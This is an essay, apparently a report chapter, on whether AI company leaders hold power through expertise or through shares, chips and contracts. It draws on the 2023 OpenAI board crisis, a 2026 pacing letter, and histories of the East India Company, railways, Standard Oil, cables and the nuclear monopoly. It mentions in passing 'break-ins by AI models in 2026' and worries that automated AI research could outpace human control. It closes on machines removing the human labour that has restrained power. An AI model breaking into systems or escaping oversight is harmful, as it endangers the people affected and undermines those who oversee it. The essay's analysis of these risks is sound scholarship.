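On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board had clear authority to do this because it governed the nonprofit that controlled the business. Its four remaining members were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors who held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

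The directors gave fuller reasons at the trial in 2026. Sutskever had written a report for the board that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Fortune (2026) quotes Toner's testimony that the directors objected to a pattern of behavior, including Altman's "resistance of board oversight", rather than to any single cause. All four directors voted to dismiss him.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Associated Press (2023) could not confirm that every signature was genuine. On the fifth day the board, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate Altman. Sutskever testified that he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

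The directors had authority over the company but too little power to make their decision last. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the staff's letter, which alleged that the board had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If a director did say this, it wasn't absurd, because the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, not to keep a business alive. But the researchers would still have had their knowledge if OpenAI had been destroyed. They could have continued their work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to the technology and the computers to run it.

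James O'Sullivan gives Microsoft most of the credit in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema. In his account, the company had no formal control over the board but decided the outcome as OpenAI's main funder and cloud provider, and the employees followed. The evidence suggests that Microsoft and the staff needed each other. Microsoft's offer would have been useless if no employees had been willing to move, and they would have had to threaten to leave for something much less certain without it.

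Nadella testified that he was worried too. Courthouse News reports that he feared a mass departure and wanted to hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, partly to keep them from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft's money and licence had not given it control over the people it needed. This fits Galbraith's view that a company's specialists could overrule the people formally in charge.

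The employees may also have acted as shareholders, since they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) quotes three former employees who had planned to sell and now expected either no sale or a lower price. The sale went through after Altman's return, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reports. People who wanted the money, trusted Altman or believed in the mission all had a reason to sign, and by Monday night refusing would have been awkward. The letter is therefore little evidence of why each person signed it.

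It does show that nearly all the experts, together with a rich ally, could defeat the board. But they used this power to bring back an executive, and the most eminent scientist involved, Ilya Sutskever, ended up on the losing side. He considered research on controlling far more powerful AI to be OpenAI's most important long-term work, and the team the company had set up to do it broke up shortly after he left in May 2024.

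### Ownership and votes

Microsoft's position has strengthened since the crisis. Its early agreements gave it no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, and capped the return on its investment. A restructuring in 2025 added those rights and removed the cap. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft now owns more of OpenAI's business than the nonprofit does. Microsoft can also take part in "major decisions" that affect how OpenAI sells its technology.

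A larger stake doesn't always mean more control. The independent directors who dismissed Altman held no shares, while Microsoft had invested billions but had no formal control over the board. Companies can also issue shares with different numbers of votes, and shareholders don't have to show any knowledge of AI to cast them. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which a founder owns 15 with ten votes each and other people own 85 with one vote each. The founder then has 150 of the 235 votes, or 64%, and can outvote the people who own most of the company.

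Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, so whoever controls SpaceX also controls xAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that SpaceX, like OpenAI and Anthropic, planned to sell shares to the public. Companies that do this have to disclose who holds their votes, so anyone will be able to work out how much say outside shareholders have, though it may be very little.

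In the 2017 dispute over control of OpenAI, nobody proposed giving the most votes to the person who knew the most about AI. That rule would probably have favoured Sutskever.

### The 2026 letter on pacing AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number of signatories later passed 1,200. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing that progress. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for a pause.

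Leaders of the AI companies supported the letter, so it was not a revolt of experts against owners. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and the chief scientist of Meta's AI work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the letter in statements to CNN (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

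The signatories' comments suggest a loose alliance. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start before the government got involved.

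Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also withheld their names; akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous people in a copy of the list. They may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers or feared their employers, although several of those employers approved of the letter.

Theories of a new class predict that experts will ask for power for themselves, but these experts asked governments to develop a way to restrain their own industry. A sceptic could answer that governments would need the same experts to design and run the controls, and that rules written with the leading companies might keep newcomers out. The letter is too general to show who would gain.

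Signing the letter also carried little risk. The employees who opposed Project Maven risked their jobs by refusing work that their managers wanted, and OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023. Because the chief executives of two leading companies supported the letter, it is much weaker evidence of what employees could achieve against them. A better test would be a dispute in which most researchers wanted to stop a training run and the owners wanted to continue.

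### Automated research and the experts' position

Engineers have often gained power by taking over other people's skills. Gnisa gives the example of machine tools, which skilled lathe operators used to control by hand. When factories introduced programmed machines, programmers took over that control, and the operators became easier to replace.

Automated AI research could do the same to AI researchers. Gnisa describes Steinhoff's prediction that data scientists will lose their privileged position as universities train more of them and AI tools take over collecting data and building models. If an AI system could also invent better training methods, the company's scarcest knowledge would be in model weights it owns. An executive with enough compute could then have the next model built without persuading hundreds of people to help.

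Partial automation might give the remaining researchers more power for a while. If AI took over nine-tenths of the work of a company's 1,000 researchers, and the company kept only 100 people to direct the AI systems, each of them would be harder to replace, and 100 people can organise a strike more easily than 1,000. They would lose this power only when the company no longer needed them. Chipmakers and cloud companies would probably gain influence as researchers lost it, since a developer would need their compute to run the AI systems that replaced its staff.

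People who lose their jobs to AI may also come to oppose AI companies. The historian Turchin argues that AI threatens the jobs of people with advanced degrees, who are better than most workers at organising against those in power. He worries most about unemployed lawyers, who have led many revolutions. Former AI researchers who own valuable shares might be less angry than lawyers with student debt. The researchers would know a great deal about the companies, but they could no longer stop a project by refusing to work on it.

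### Founders who tell society what to do

Three critics argue that something like rule by an intellectual elite is nevertheless emerging. Their case is mostly about founders and investors, not research staff.

In *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley*, published in The Ideas Letter, the writer Evgeny Morozov uses the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's distinction between intellectuals who act as "legislators", telling society which rules to follow, and "interpreters", who explain one group of people to another. Morozov thinks technology founders begin as interpreters of a future they describe as inevitable, then demand the laws and spending that this future supposedly requires. His example is Altman, who predicted that AI would destroy jobs, proposed a universal basic income as the remedy, funded research on it and started Worldcoin, a company that could profit from it.

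Rich industrialists have long paid think tanks to argue for them, but the founders Morozov describes write their own essays, own the platforms where people read them, and invest in companies that put the ideas into practice. He calls them "oligarch-intellectuals" and says their advantages are huge fortunes, a reputation for predicting technology, and ownership of the places where people debate. Only the reputation is a claim to knowledge. Someone with the same opinions but without the money and platforms would probably have very few readers.

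Morozov also uses Gouldner's theory, but his evidence counts against treating the owners and employees of AI companies as a single new class. He cites research on political donations by 200,000 employees in 18 industries, which found that technology workers were among the most liberal. Only two industries had a wider political gap between workers and bosses. In his account, founders saw their technical staff as a threat after the protests over military and immigration contracts, and attacked "wokeness" partly to control them. If he is right, the owners fought the new class and largely won. But the research covers the whole technology industry, so the gap may be smaller at frontier AI companies.

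Marina Calloni proposes the word "sophocracy" in her chapter of *Democracy's Discontent* (Archibugi, Calloni and colleagues, 2026). She means a system whose rulers control the tools people use to gain knowledge, such as platforms and AI systems, and justify this by claiming to know more. Unlike technocrats, who solve the problems a government gives them, sophocrats influence what anyone sees as a problem. For example, a technocrat might design a tax on data centres, while the owner of a popular AI assistant could affect whether its users hear that data centres are a problem.

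Calloni's main example is the investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir. Thiel argues that the West has almost stopped inventing important things, partly because of democratic procedures. Calloni reads this as a claim that the few people who can still create the future are entitled to do so with little interference. Estlund's objection applies here too, because a talent for starting companies is not a reason for others to obey the founder.

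Calloni distinguishes sophocracy from oligarchy by saying that oligarchs' power rests on wealth, while sophocrats justify theirs by knowledge. This compares the source of one group's power with the other group's justification for it. A billionaire founder can have power that rests on wealth and justify it by knowledge, so the distinction can't be used to decide which group a founder belongs to. Calloni does recognise that sophocrats combine wealth, political influence and control over knowledge.

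Her strongest point is that owning an AI assistant gives the owner power over what other people know, even if the owner knows nothing about AI. The owner of a newspaper can similarly influence what readers know without being a good journalist, but the owner of an AI assistant can do so on a much larger scale.

Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon and refused only to drop its last two restrictions, though Calloni presents it as a hopeful exception because it refused military work. It gave up business for a principle, but it was still a private company deciding what a government could do with a powerful tool, which is close to what worries Calloni about Palantir.

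O'Sullivan argues that AI companies benefit from talking about superintelligence. Developers who warn that AI might destroy humanity can present themselves as reluctant guardians who need enormous investment and few restrictions. Each can also say that slowing down would let someone less careful win. O'Sullivan thinks this talk draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers who have to keep pace with an algorithm, and concludes that the real purpose is profit.

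His evidence that the companies benefit from these warnings is stronger than his evidence that they invented them for that purpose. He himself traces the idea of self-improving machines to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, long before there were AI companies to promote. The warnings also led to obligations for developers. He notes that an American executive order required companies building the largest models to share technical information with the government, which would be a strange result if the warnings were a campaign against regulation. After the break-ins by AI models in 2026, dangerous AI behaviour was itself a present harm and no longer only a distraction from others.

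### The case that they are ordinary oligarchs

On the rival view, AI founders and investors are rich people using their wealth to gain political influence, as rich people have often done. Their talk about knowledge makes this more acceptable, but they would have much the same power without it. O'Sullivan's essay supports this view at least as well as it supports the idea of an intellectual elite, since he thinks the companies drop their principles whenever these conflict with profit.

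Gane and Burrows (2026) similarly argue in *Sociology and the Politics of AI* that the language of AI safety often makes private control over important systems look legitimate, because governments listen to anyone who claims to be guarding humanity from a grave danger. They trace the politics of investors such as Thiel to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book in which James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg predicted that technology would let a mobile elite move its wealth where democracies could not tax it. Protecting a fortune from taxes is a common aim among the rich and has little to do with being an intellectual.

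Thiel's investments support this reading. In a 2020 preface to the book, he wrote that AI favours central control and cryptocurrency favours freedom. He prefers freedom, but he put business ahead of his theory by backing OpenAI and building Palantir, which has a contract with Britain's National Health Service initially worth £330 million. Gane and Burrows say that they trace shared ideas and don't prove that the book caused anything.

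The oligarch view is weaker at explaining how these companies began. Sutskever and Brockman kept Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, from taking control in 2017. Seven leaders of OpenAI later founded Anthropic, and they could raise money largely because investors believed they knew how to build frontier models. In both cases, people with rare knowledge prevailed over someone richer or found other rich people to back them. But both companies then needed billions of dollars for compute, which brought in investors. Knowledge may therefore be a good way to gain control of an AI company, but keeping control depends on shares, chips and contracts.

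### Source or justification?

Knowledge is the source of someone's power if they would lose that power once the knowledge became common, and a justification for it if they would keep the power but need another argument. A founder whose power came from expertise and one whose power came from shares would both say that they know best, so their speeches can't show where their power comes from.

The sincerity of AI companies' leaders doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was expensive, which is evidence that its leaders meant what they said about dangerous uses. But they could refuse on the company's behalf because they ran it. A researcher there with the same opinion and better technical knowledge could only have advised them or resigned.

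Disputes between the people who have the knowledge and the people who have the property are better evidence, and the record so far is mixed. Sutskever and Brockman resisted Musk in 2017, and Google's engineers ended their company's work on Maven in 2018. In OpenAI's 2023 leadership dispute, the staff won with Microsoft's help, while the company's chief scientist lost. These cases became public because they were dramatic. A fair count would also include disagreements in which a manager overruled a researcher and nobody outside the company heard about it.

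Another test of whether a company's power depends on exclusive knowledge is whether it declines when rivals catch up. OpenAI has lost the long lead that GPT-4 gave it, but its valuation rose about tenfold, from $86 billion in late 2023 to $852 billion in March 2026. Investors must have been paying for something besides exclusive knowledge, such as its customers and its access to compute. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the whole market grew and OpenAI still knew how to build models that very few organisations could match.

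Automated research would provide the clearest test of whether power in AI companies comes from knowledge. If an owner could get the next model without the researchers, a threatened walkout like the one in 2023 would give staff very little leverage. If executives still kept their influence over governments and customers, it would come from their ownership and positions, even if they attributed it to their expertise. If that influence passed instead to the people who best understood the automated systems, theories of a new class would fit AI companies much better than they do now.

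## Which histories of companies and states resemble the AI case?

If the heads of AI companies owe most of their power to shares, chips and contracts, then companies and states that gained an advantage through a charter, capital, infrastructure or weapons are better precedents for them than mandarins or technocrats. The most extreme example is the English East India Company, which began as a trading business and came to rule most of India.

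### The East India Company

On 31 December 1600 Queen Elizabeth I gave the East India Company, a group of London merchants, a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The charter did not stop Dutch or Portuguese traders, and the Crown could sell the same privilege again. Over the next century English governments licensed competing merchants and made the company lend them money to keep its monopoly.

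Writers disagree about whether the charter already allowed conquest. The historian William Dalrymple writes that it authorised the company from the start to found colonies and wage war, in *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, a 2026 New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next. The political scientist Allison Stanger, quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom*, thinks it allowed only trade and the defence of trade. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Anarchy*, Dalrymple's book of that name describes the charter as ambiguous. A charter of 1661 explicitly let the company make war on non-Christian rulers, and in 1677 the company also gained the right to mint coins. The English Crown therefore gave the company several powers of a state long before the company made any large conquests.

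Parker (1977) finds that for about 150 years the East India Company's directors in London, who were merchants and financiers, resisted their employees' attempts to acquire territory. They changed course in the mid-eighteenth century, when the Mughal empire was breaking up and the French were competing for influence in India. The company's soldiers were better trained and armed than most of their opponents. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 of them defeated an army of nearly 40,000, according to the National Army Museum.

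The following August, the defeated Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, signed over to the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Globeistan's *The East India Company* describes this as "an act of involuntary privatisation", in which the emperor dismissed his revenue officials and English traders replaced them. About 20 million people lived in these provinces. Their taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory, which brought in more taxes. The company had become what historians call a company-state, a company that also governs, taxes or wages war.

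Published figures for the East India Company's army vary, partly because they refer to different years. *Indian Army* gives numbers for the three regional armies that add up to 18,230 men in 1763 and 154,500 in 1805. The Victorian Web reproduces an 1856 gazetteer that counted 249,399 in 1845, which fits the total of over 250,000 in Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company*. Dalrymple's figure of about 200,000 by 1803, "roughly twice the size of the standing British Army", is harder to accept. The 1805 total would be twice the British army only if Britain had about 77,000 soldiers, and it had far more than that under arms against Napoleon.

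The company also had influence in London. A parliamentary investigation in 1693 found that it had used shares to buy the support of ministers and MPs. Dalrymple writes that about 40% of MPs were shareholders, though he gives no year. NDTV's *ईस्ट इंडिया कंपनी जैसा साम्राज्य खड़ा कर रहे हैं AI दिग्गज*, an account of his argument, reports that about a quarter of MPs in the 1770s held shares or took a salary from the company. Even the 40% figure is weak evidence that the company controlled Parliament, because shareholders often fought one another for control of the company. Politicians' ignorance of India may have protected the company as much as bribery did. Bowen (2009), in *The policy-makers*, argues that most politicians in the 1760s were ill-equipped to deal with India, which Parliament had rarely discussed before.

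Parliament's first big dispute with the East India Company, in 1767, was over who owned Bengal's revenues. Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (2019) quotes one proposal that treated the state and the company as "joint captors" and gave the state the larger share because it had contributed more ships and men. Others thought the company had the stronger claim. The company kept the revenues and agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year.

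The company could not keep up the payments. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million people in Bengal, while the company went on collecting taxes, and a banking crisis in 1772 left it short of cash. The next year the government lent the company £1.4 million and in exchange passed a law regulating how it ruled. In 1784 Parliament set up a board of ministers to supervise the company's political and military decisions. Both laws came before the 1788 impeachment of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, and the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795, though Dalrymple treats the impeachment as the moment when the state finally asserted itself. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813, under pressure from British manufacturers who wanted to sell there, and its China monopoly in 1833.

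By then the company was mostly a government that the British state supervised, and a revolt by its own soldiers ended its rule. In 1845, 235,684 of its 249,399 soldiers were Indian, or about 94%. In May 1857 Indian regiments at Meerut mutinied over pay, promotion, distant wars and fears for their caste and religion, and the revolt spread across northern India. The British defeated it, but in 1858 the Crown took over the company's territory and army. The company closed in 1874.

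Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* quotes Dalrymple's conclusion that "states can master corporations". Britain did master the East India Company, but it took a near-bankruptcy, a war and 85 years from the first regulating law. For Indians, the takeover changed less than the phrase suggests, because a foreign government they had not elected ruled them until 1947.

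Dalrymple has become more worried about the comparison between technology companies and the East India Company. History News Network's *William Dalrymple’s Case Study* quotes his earlier view that modern corporations are "tame beasts" beside the East India Company. He now points to the $36 million that the biggest technology firms spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, and to their growing military work. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, accepts that technology companies have less economic and military strength than the East India Company had, but argues that they have more cultural and political influence worldwide.

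Stanger thinks that AI companies are taking over public functions in the same gradual way, but in months instead of generations. Her main example is Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, which gained access to federal payment systems in 2025. But Musk had that access because a president allowed it, and Musk soon left. The East India Company could disobey London because it collected its own taxes, commanded its own troops and operated in Bengal, about six months away by ship. American AI companies keep many of their data centres in the United States, where officials could shut off the power the same day.

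### Railways and Standard Oil

American railways resemble AI companies more closely in how they made money. A railway had to pay for its track before it sold a ticket. Once the track existed, any fare above the cost of running the train was better than no fare, so two railways on the same route would cut prices until neither could pay its debts. A railway that had a town to itself could charge what it liked. AI developers are in roughly the same position as the railways that shared a route. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes rivals with very similar models and no patents to protect them that have begun offering discounts of up to 75%.

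Railways needed politicians from the start. The federal government gave them about 130 million acres of land, and in 1872 newspapers revealed that members of Congress had received cheap shares in Crédit Mobilier, the firm that built part of the first transcontinental line. According to an interview by the journalist Derek Thompson, the railway companies invented modern lobbying, though American corruption was much older.

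Railway companies also had power that didn't depend on bribes. In Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman notes that a company could decide which land became valuable by choosing where to put its tracks and stations. In November 1883 the railways divided the United States into time zones to simplify their timetables, and most cities reset their clocks. Congress didn't put the zones into law until 1918. The companies' decision bound millions of people who had no vote on it, although most found it convenient.

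Zuckerman expects AI companies to gain similar influence over what people buy and whom they vote for, because people will increasingly get their information from AI. He also compares AI investment with railway building, which took 2.24% of American GDP a year between 1870 and 1890. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts that AI data centres will take 3.63% a year from 2025 to 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total, which is more than the companies themselves estimate. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that for the investment to pay off, AI revenue would have to reach $3.5 trillion in 2032, about the same share of GDP as Americans spend on food.

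High spending doesn't necessarily concentrate an industry. The railway boom produced too many competing lines, and much of the concentration came after the busts. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, reports that the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 led to the bankruptcy of more than a hundred railways. After another panic in 1893, courts controlled railways with about a quarter of the country's track.

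A bankrupt railway usually kept running under new owners. Suppose a company borrows $10 million at 6% to build a line, so it owes $600,000 a year in interest. If the line earns only $300,000 a year, the company fails, but someone who buys the line for $4 million earns 7.5% a year. People with cash after a crash can therefore buy their rivals cheaply and end the price war between them. The banker J. P. Morgan reorganised many of the railways that failed in the 1890s, often by persuading shareholders to hand their votes to trustees he had chosen. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of American track. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that an AI bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals in the same way unless regulators act first.

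In AI, it is less certain what a buyer would get. Smith's *AI Data Centers Are Not the Railroads of Today* points out that railway tracks stayed useful for decades after the companies that laid them went bankrupt. AI chips go out of date in a few years, although the buildings and power connections last longer. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that a bust may not spread the benefits as earlier ones did, because the big cloud companies may be able to take much of what AI developers earn. However, it notes that open-weight models could have the opposite effect. Someone who has downloaded one can keep using it after its developer fails, as farmers kept using the tracks.

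Standard Oil used the railways to become a monopoly. John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded it in 1870, and at its peak it controlled about 90% of American oil refining. *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* (2026) attributes this to secret railway rebates, predatory pricing and the purchase of rivals, not to efficiency. Suppose every refiner pays 50 cents to ship a barrel and makes 10 cents in profit. If the railway secretly returns 20 cents to one of them, that refiner can cut its price by 15 cents and still make 15 cents a barrel, while a rival that matches the price loses 5 cents. A cloud company that sold compute to one AI developer at a discount could help it undercut other developers in the same way.

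The claim about efficiency is too strong. Standard Oil was also good at refining, and the price of kerosene fell by more than half as it grew. In 1958 the economist John McGee reviewed the evidence from the government's case and found little sign that the company had sold below cost to ruin competitors, which would have cost more than buying them.

Federal regulation began in 1887 with a law requiring "reasonable" railway rates, but the courts weakened it, and the regulator couldn't set maximum rates until 1906. The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 banned monopolisation. In 1911, 41 years after Standard Oil was founded, the Supreme Court used the act to break it into 34 companies. By then the company's share of refining had fallen below two-thirds, because other firms had grown up around new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere. Rockefeller kept his shares in the successor companies and became richer.

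Neither Rockefeller nor the railway owners ever governed the country. They bought favours from officials who could withdraw them, and voters eventually elected people who did. They also depended on many workers. American railways employed about a million people by 1900, and when a strike stopped most traffic west of Chicago in 1894, the owners needed President Cleveland to send in the army to get their trains running again.

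### Britain's submarine cables

The first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic began working in 1866, and over the next decades British companies built most of the world's undersea network. They had capital from London, factories and ships to make and lay cables, and good access to gutta-percha, a tree sap from Southeast Asia that insulated the wires. In *The Invisible Weapon* (1991), the historian Daniel Headrick estimates that British owners held about two-thirds of the world's cables in 1892. Most of these cables were private, but the government paid for some routes that had military value but were unprofitable in peacetime.

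Like AI, the network was useful to almost everyone, including merchants, newspapers and foreign governments. This gave Britain the power to read the messages passing through and to refuse to carry them. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described both kinds of power in a 2019 article about modern networks.

France learned how much this mattered in 1898, when British and French expeditions confronted each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile. The British commander could telegraph London, while the French government could hear from its own officer only over British lines. France backed down, mainly because its navy was much weaker. The next year, during the Boer War, Britain censored telegrams to southern Africa, including those of neutral countries. Germany and France then spent heavily on their own cables. A German line reached New York in 1900, and by 1908 Britain's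 share of the world's cables had fallen to just over half.

These alternatives didn't last long in a war against the strongest navy. On 5 August 1914, a few hours after Britain declared war, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Britain's own network was much harder to cut. In 1911, a government committee had calculated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain.

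Germany still had radio and could sometimes use neutral countries' lines. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance to Mexico in case the United States entered the war. The message went over an American diplomatic cable that passed through Britain, where codebreakers read it. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war that April, though German submarine attacks were probably a bigger reason. The cables helped Britain greatly, but Germany fought for more than four years without its own cables, and Britain needed millions of soldiers to win.

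Long-distance radio, which needed no cable that a navy could cut, then removed most of the advantage. In 1919 the American government encouraged the creation of the Radio Corporation of America to keep radio out of British hands. In the 1920s short-wave radio became so much cheaper than cable that British cable companies had to merge with their radio competitor to survive.

A government that uses a closed AI model depends on the developer much as an embassy depended on a British cable. The developer may be able to read what the government asks, and it can cut off the service. It can also influence the answer, which no telegraph company could do. Dalrymple's example of Musk's Starlink satellites, which carried Ukraine's military communications after Russian strikes in 2022, is even closer to the cables, but it concerns communications, not AI.

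AI models are easier to copy than cable networks. France had to make and lay thousands of miles of cable to escape British control, whereas a ministry can download an open-weight model that is a few months behind the best. The ministry would still need chips to run it, however, and the United States and its allies control the most important steps in making them, much as Britain controlled the cables.

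### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is the closest precedent for a single state holding a technology that could defeat everyone else. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August, and no other country had one until August 1949.

The government held this advantage from the start. Private firms such as DuPont built and ran factories for the bomb project, but only under contract. A 1946 law put the country's nuclear material under government ownership and stopped officials from sharing secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped design the bomb. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

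American leaders considered giving up their monopoly on nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed as a negotiator, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines onwards. No country could veto the punishment of a state that cheated. The United States would stop making bombs and destroy those it had only after the controls were working.

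The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy all nuclear weapons, which only the United States had, and discuss inspections afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto. Each side's plan required the other to take the risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States with no means of checking whether Stalin was building his own bombs, which he was. The United States also tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan in December by 10 votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. *Silicon Sovereigns*, discussing a history by Waqar Zaidi, notes that only more modest international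 oversight survived from such schemes.

The American atomic monopoly gave the United States surprisingly little control over other countries. Between 1945 and 1949 the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Mao Zedong's armies won most of China. In June 1948 Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. An airlift defeated the blockade, delivering more than two million tons of supplies over the eleven months before Stalin lifted it.

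One reason was that America had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later. The threat to use them was also hard to believe, because killing a hundred thousand people to reopen a road would have horrified American voters and allies, and the Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe. Stalin could therefore resist demands on smaller matters. The bomb may have prevented larger Soviet moves, but we can't know how many.

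Research on later nuclear powers is divided on the same question. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that states with nuclear weapons were generally no better than other states at forcing opponents to give way. Matthew Kroenig studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with more of them usually did better. Neither finding fits the years of monopoly exactly, because most of Sechser and Fuhrmann's nuclear cases and all of Kroenig's come from after 1949.

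The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had thought this might take up to 20 years, and that summer the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Spies, especially the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb. The historian David Holloway estimates that this saved one or two years. So even without spies, the American monopoly would probably have ended by 1951, because the Soviet Union had good physicists and was willing to spend whatever it took.

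The atomic bomb is a poor guide to what a government could do with a large lead in AI, because a bomb can only destroy. A state can threaten others with it but rarely gains anything by dropping it. Strong AI would be useful every day for spying, designing weapons or running factories, without a decision as terrible as bombing a city. If AI systems did improve themselves, as bombs cannot, the leader's advantage might grow over a period as long as the four years in which the American nuclear lead shrank.

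### Comparing the four cases

| Case | From advantage to political power | How others caught up or got round it | People needed | How the state took control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 165 years, from charter to Bengal's taxes | British manufacturers lobbied to end the monopoly | About 250,000 soldiers by 1845 | Regulation from 1773, takeover in 1858 |
| Railways and Standard Oil | A few decades at most | Competing lines and new oilfields | About a million railway workers by 1900 | Regulation from 1887, break-up in 1911 |
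| British cables | 32 years, from the Atlantic cable to Fashoda | New cables, then radio | Telegraph staff, and a navy to protect the lines | Subsidies, and direct control in wartime |
| Nuclear monopoly | Military power at once, but little ability to compel | A Soviet bomb after four years | 130,000 on the bomb project at its peak | State ownership from the start |

In all four cases the state helped create the advantage it later had to control or defend. England granted the charter, Congress gave away the land, Britain subsidised the cables, and Washington paid for the bomb. American AI companies have had less direct help, but they rely on the government for export controls, defence contracts and permission to build. This gives officials some power over them, as the Pentagon showed when it issued Anthropic an ultimatum and ordered the removal of its models ten days later.

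Governments usually acted late. Britain regulated the East India Company after a famine and a near-bankruptcy, and ended its rule after a rebellion. Congress took decades to give railway regulators real powers. That delay was bearable partly because the companies' power grew slowly too. If AI changed the balance of power within a year or two, the same delay could let a company entrench itself. But a modern government can act faster than an eighteenth-century Parliament that waited months for letters from Calcutta.

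Rivals often found other ways to compete instead of copying an advantage. Radio made the telegraph cables less important, and Texan oil weakened Standard Oil before the Supreme Court ordered its breakup. A company whose lead depends on training bigger models than anyone else could lose it if someone found a method that needed far fewer chips. Copying is also much easier in AI than in any of the four cases. The Soviet Union, for example, needed four years and an enormous industrial effort to build an atomic bomb from a stolen design.

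Some popular claims about these precedents are therefore too strong. The East India Company is weak evidence that a rich technology company will turn into a state, because it already had legal permission to make war and found a collapsing empire to tax, half a year's journey from its own government. The nuclear monopoly doesn't prove that a technological lead brings dominance, but a lead in AI could still be harmful because AI can do much more than threaten. Railways are better evidence that heavy investment can end in concentration after a crash, though they remained under laws that their owners could influence but not abolish.

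Dalrymple's claim that states can master corporations has better support, but Britain and the United States were unusually strong states, and both companies are famous partly because a government finally won. The claim also leaves out what the state does with the power afterwards. In India, the Crown took over the company's army and taxes and kept ruling without the consent of the people it taxed. A government that nationalised a dominant AI company might become the only holder of the same power.

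The biggest difference between these cases and the future that worries people about AI is that these companies and states depended on human labour. The sepoys' mutiny failed but still ended the East India Company's rule, and railway owners needed federal troops to defeat a strike. The American government couldn't use its nuclear weapons without considering what voters, allies and its own officers would accept. AI companies still depend on people. In 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, then reinstated him after most employees threatened to leave. Machines that could replace soldiers, engineers and clerks would remove the restraint that this dependence creates, and history has no case of a company or state that ruled without people in those jobs.
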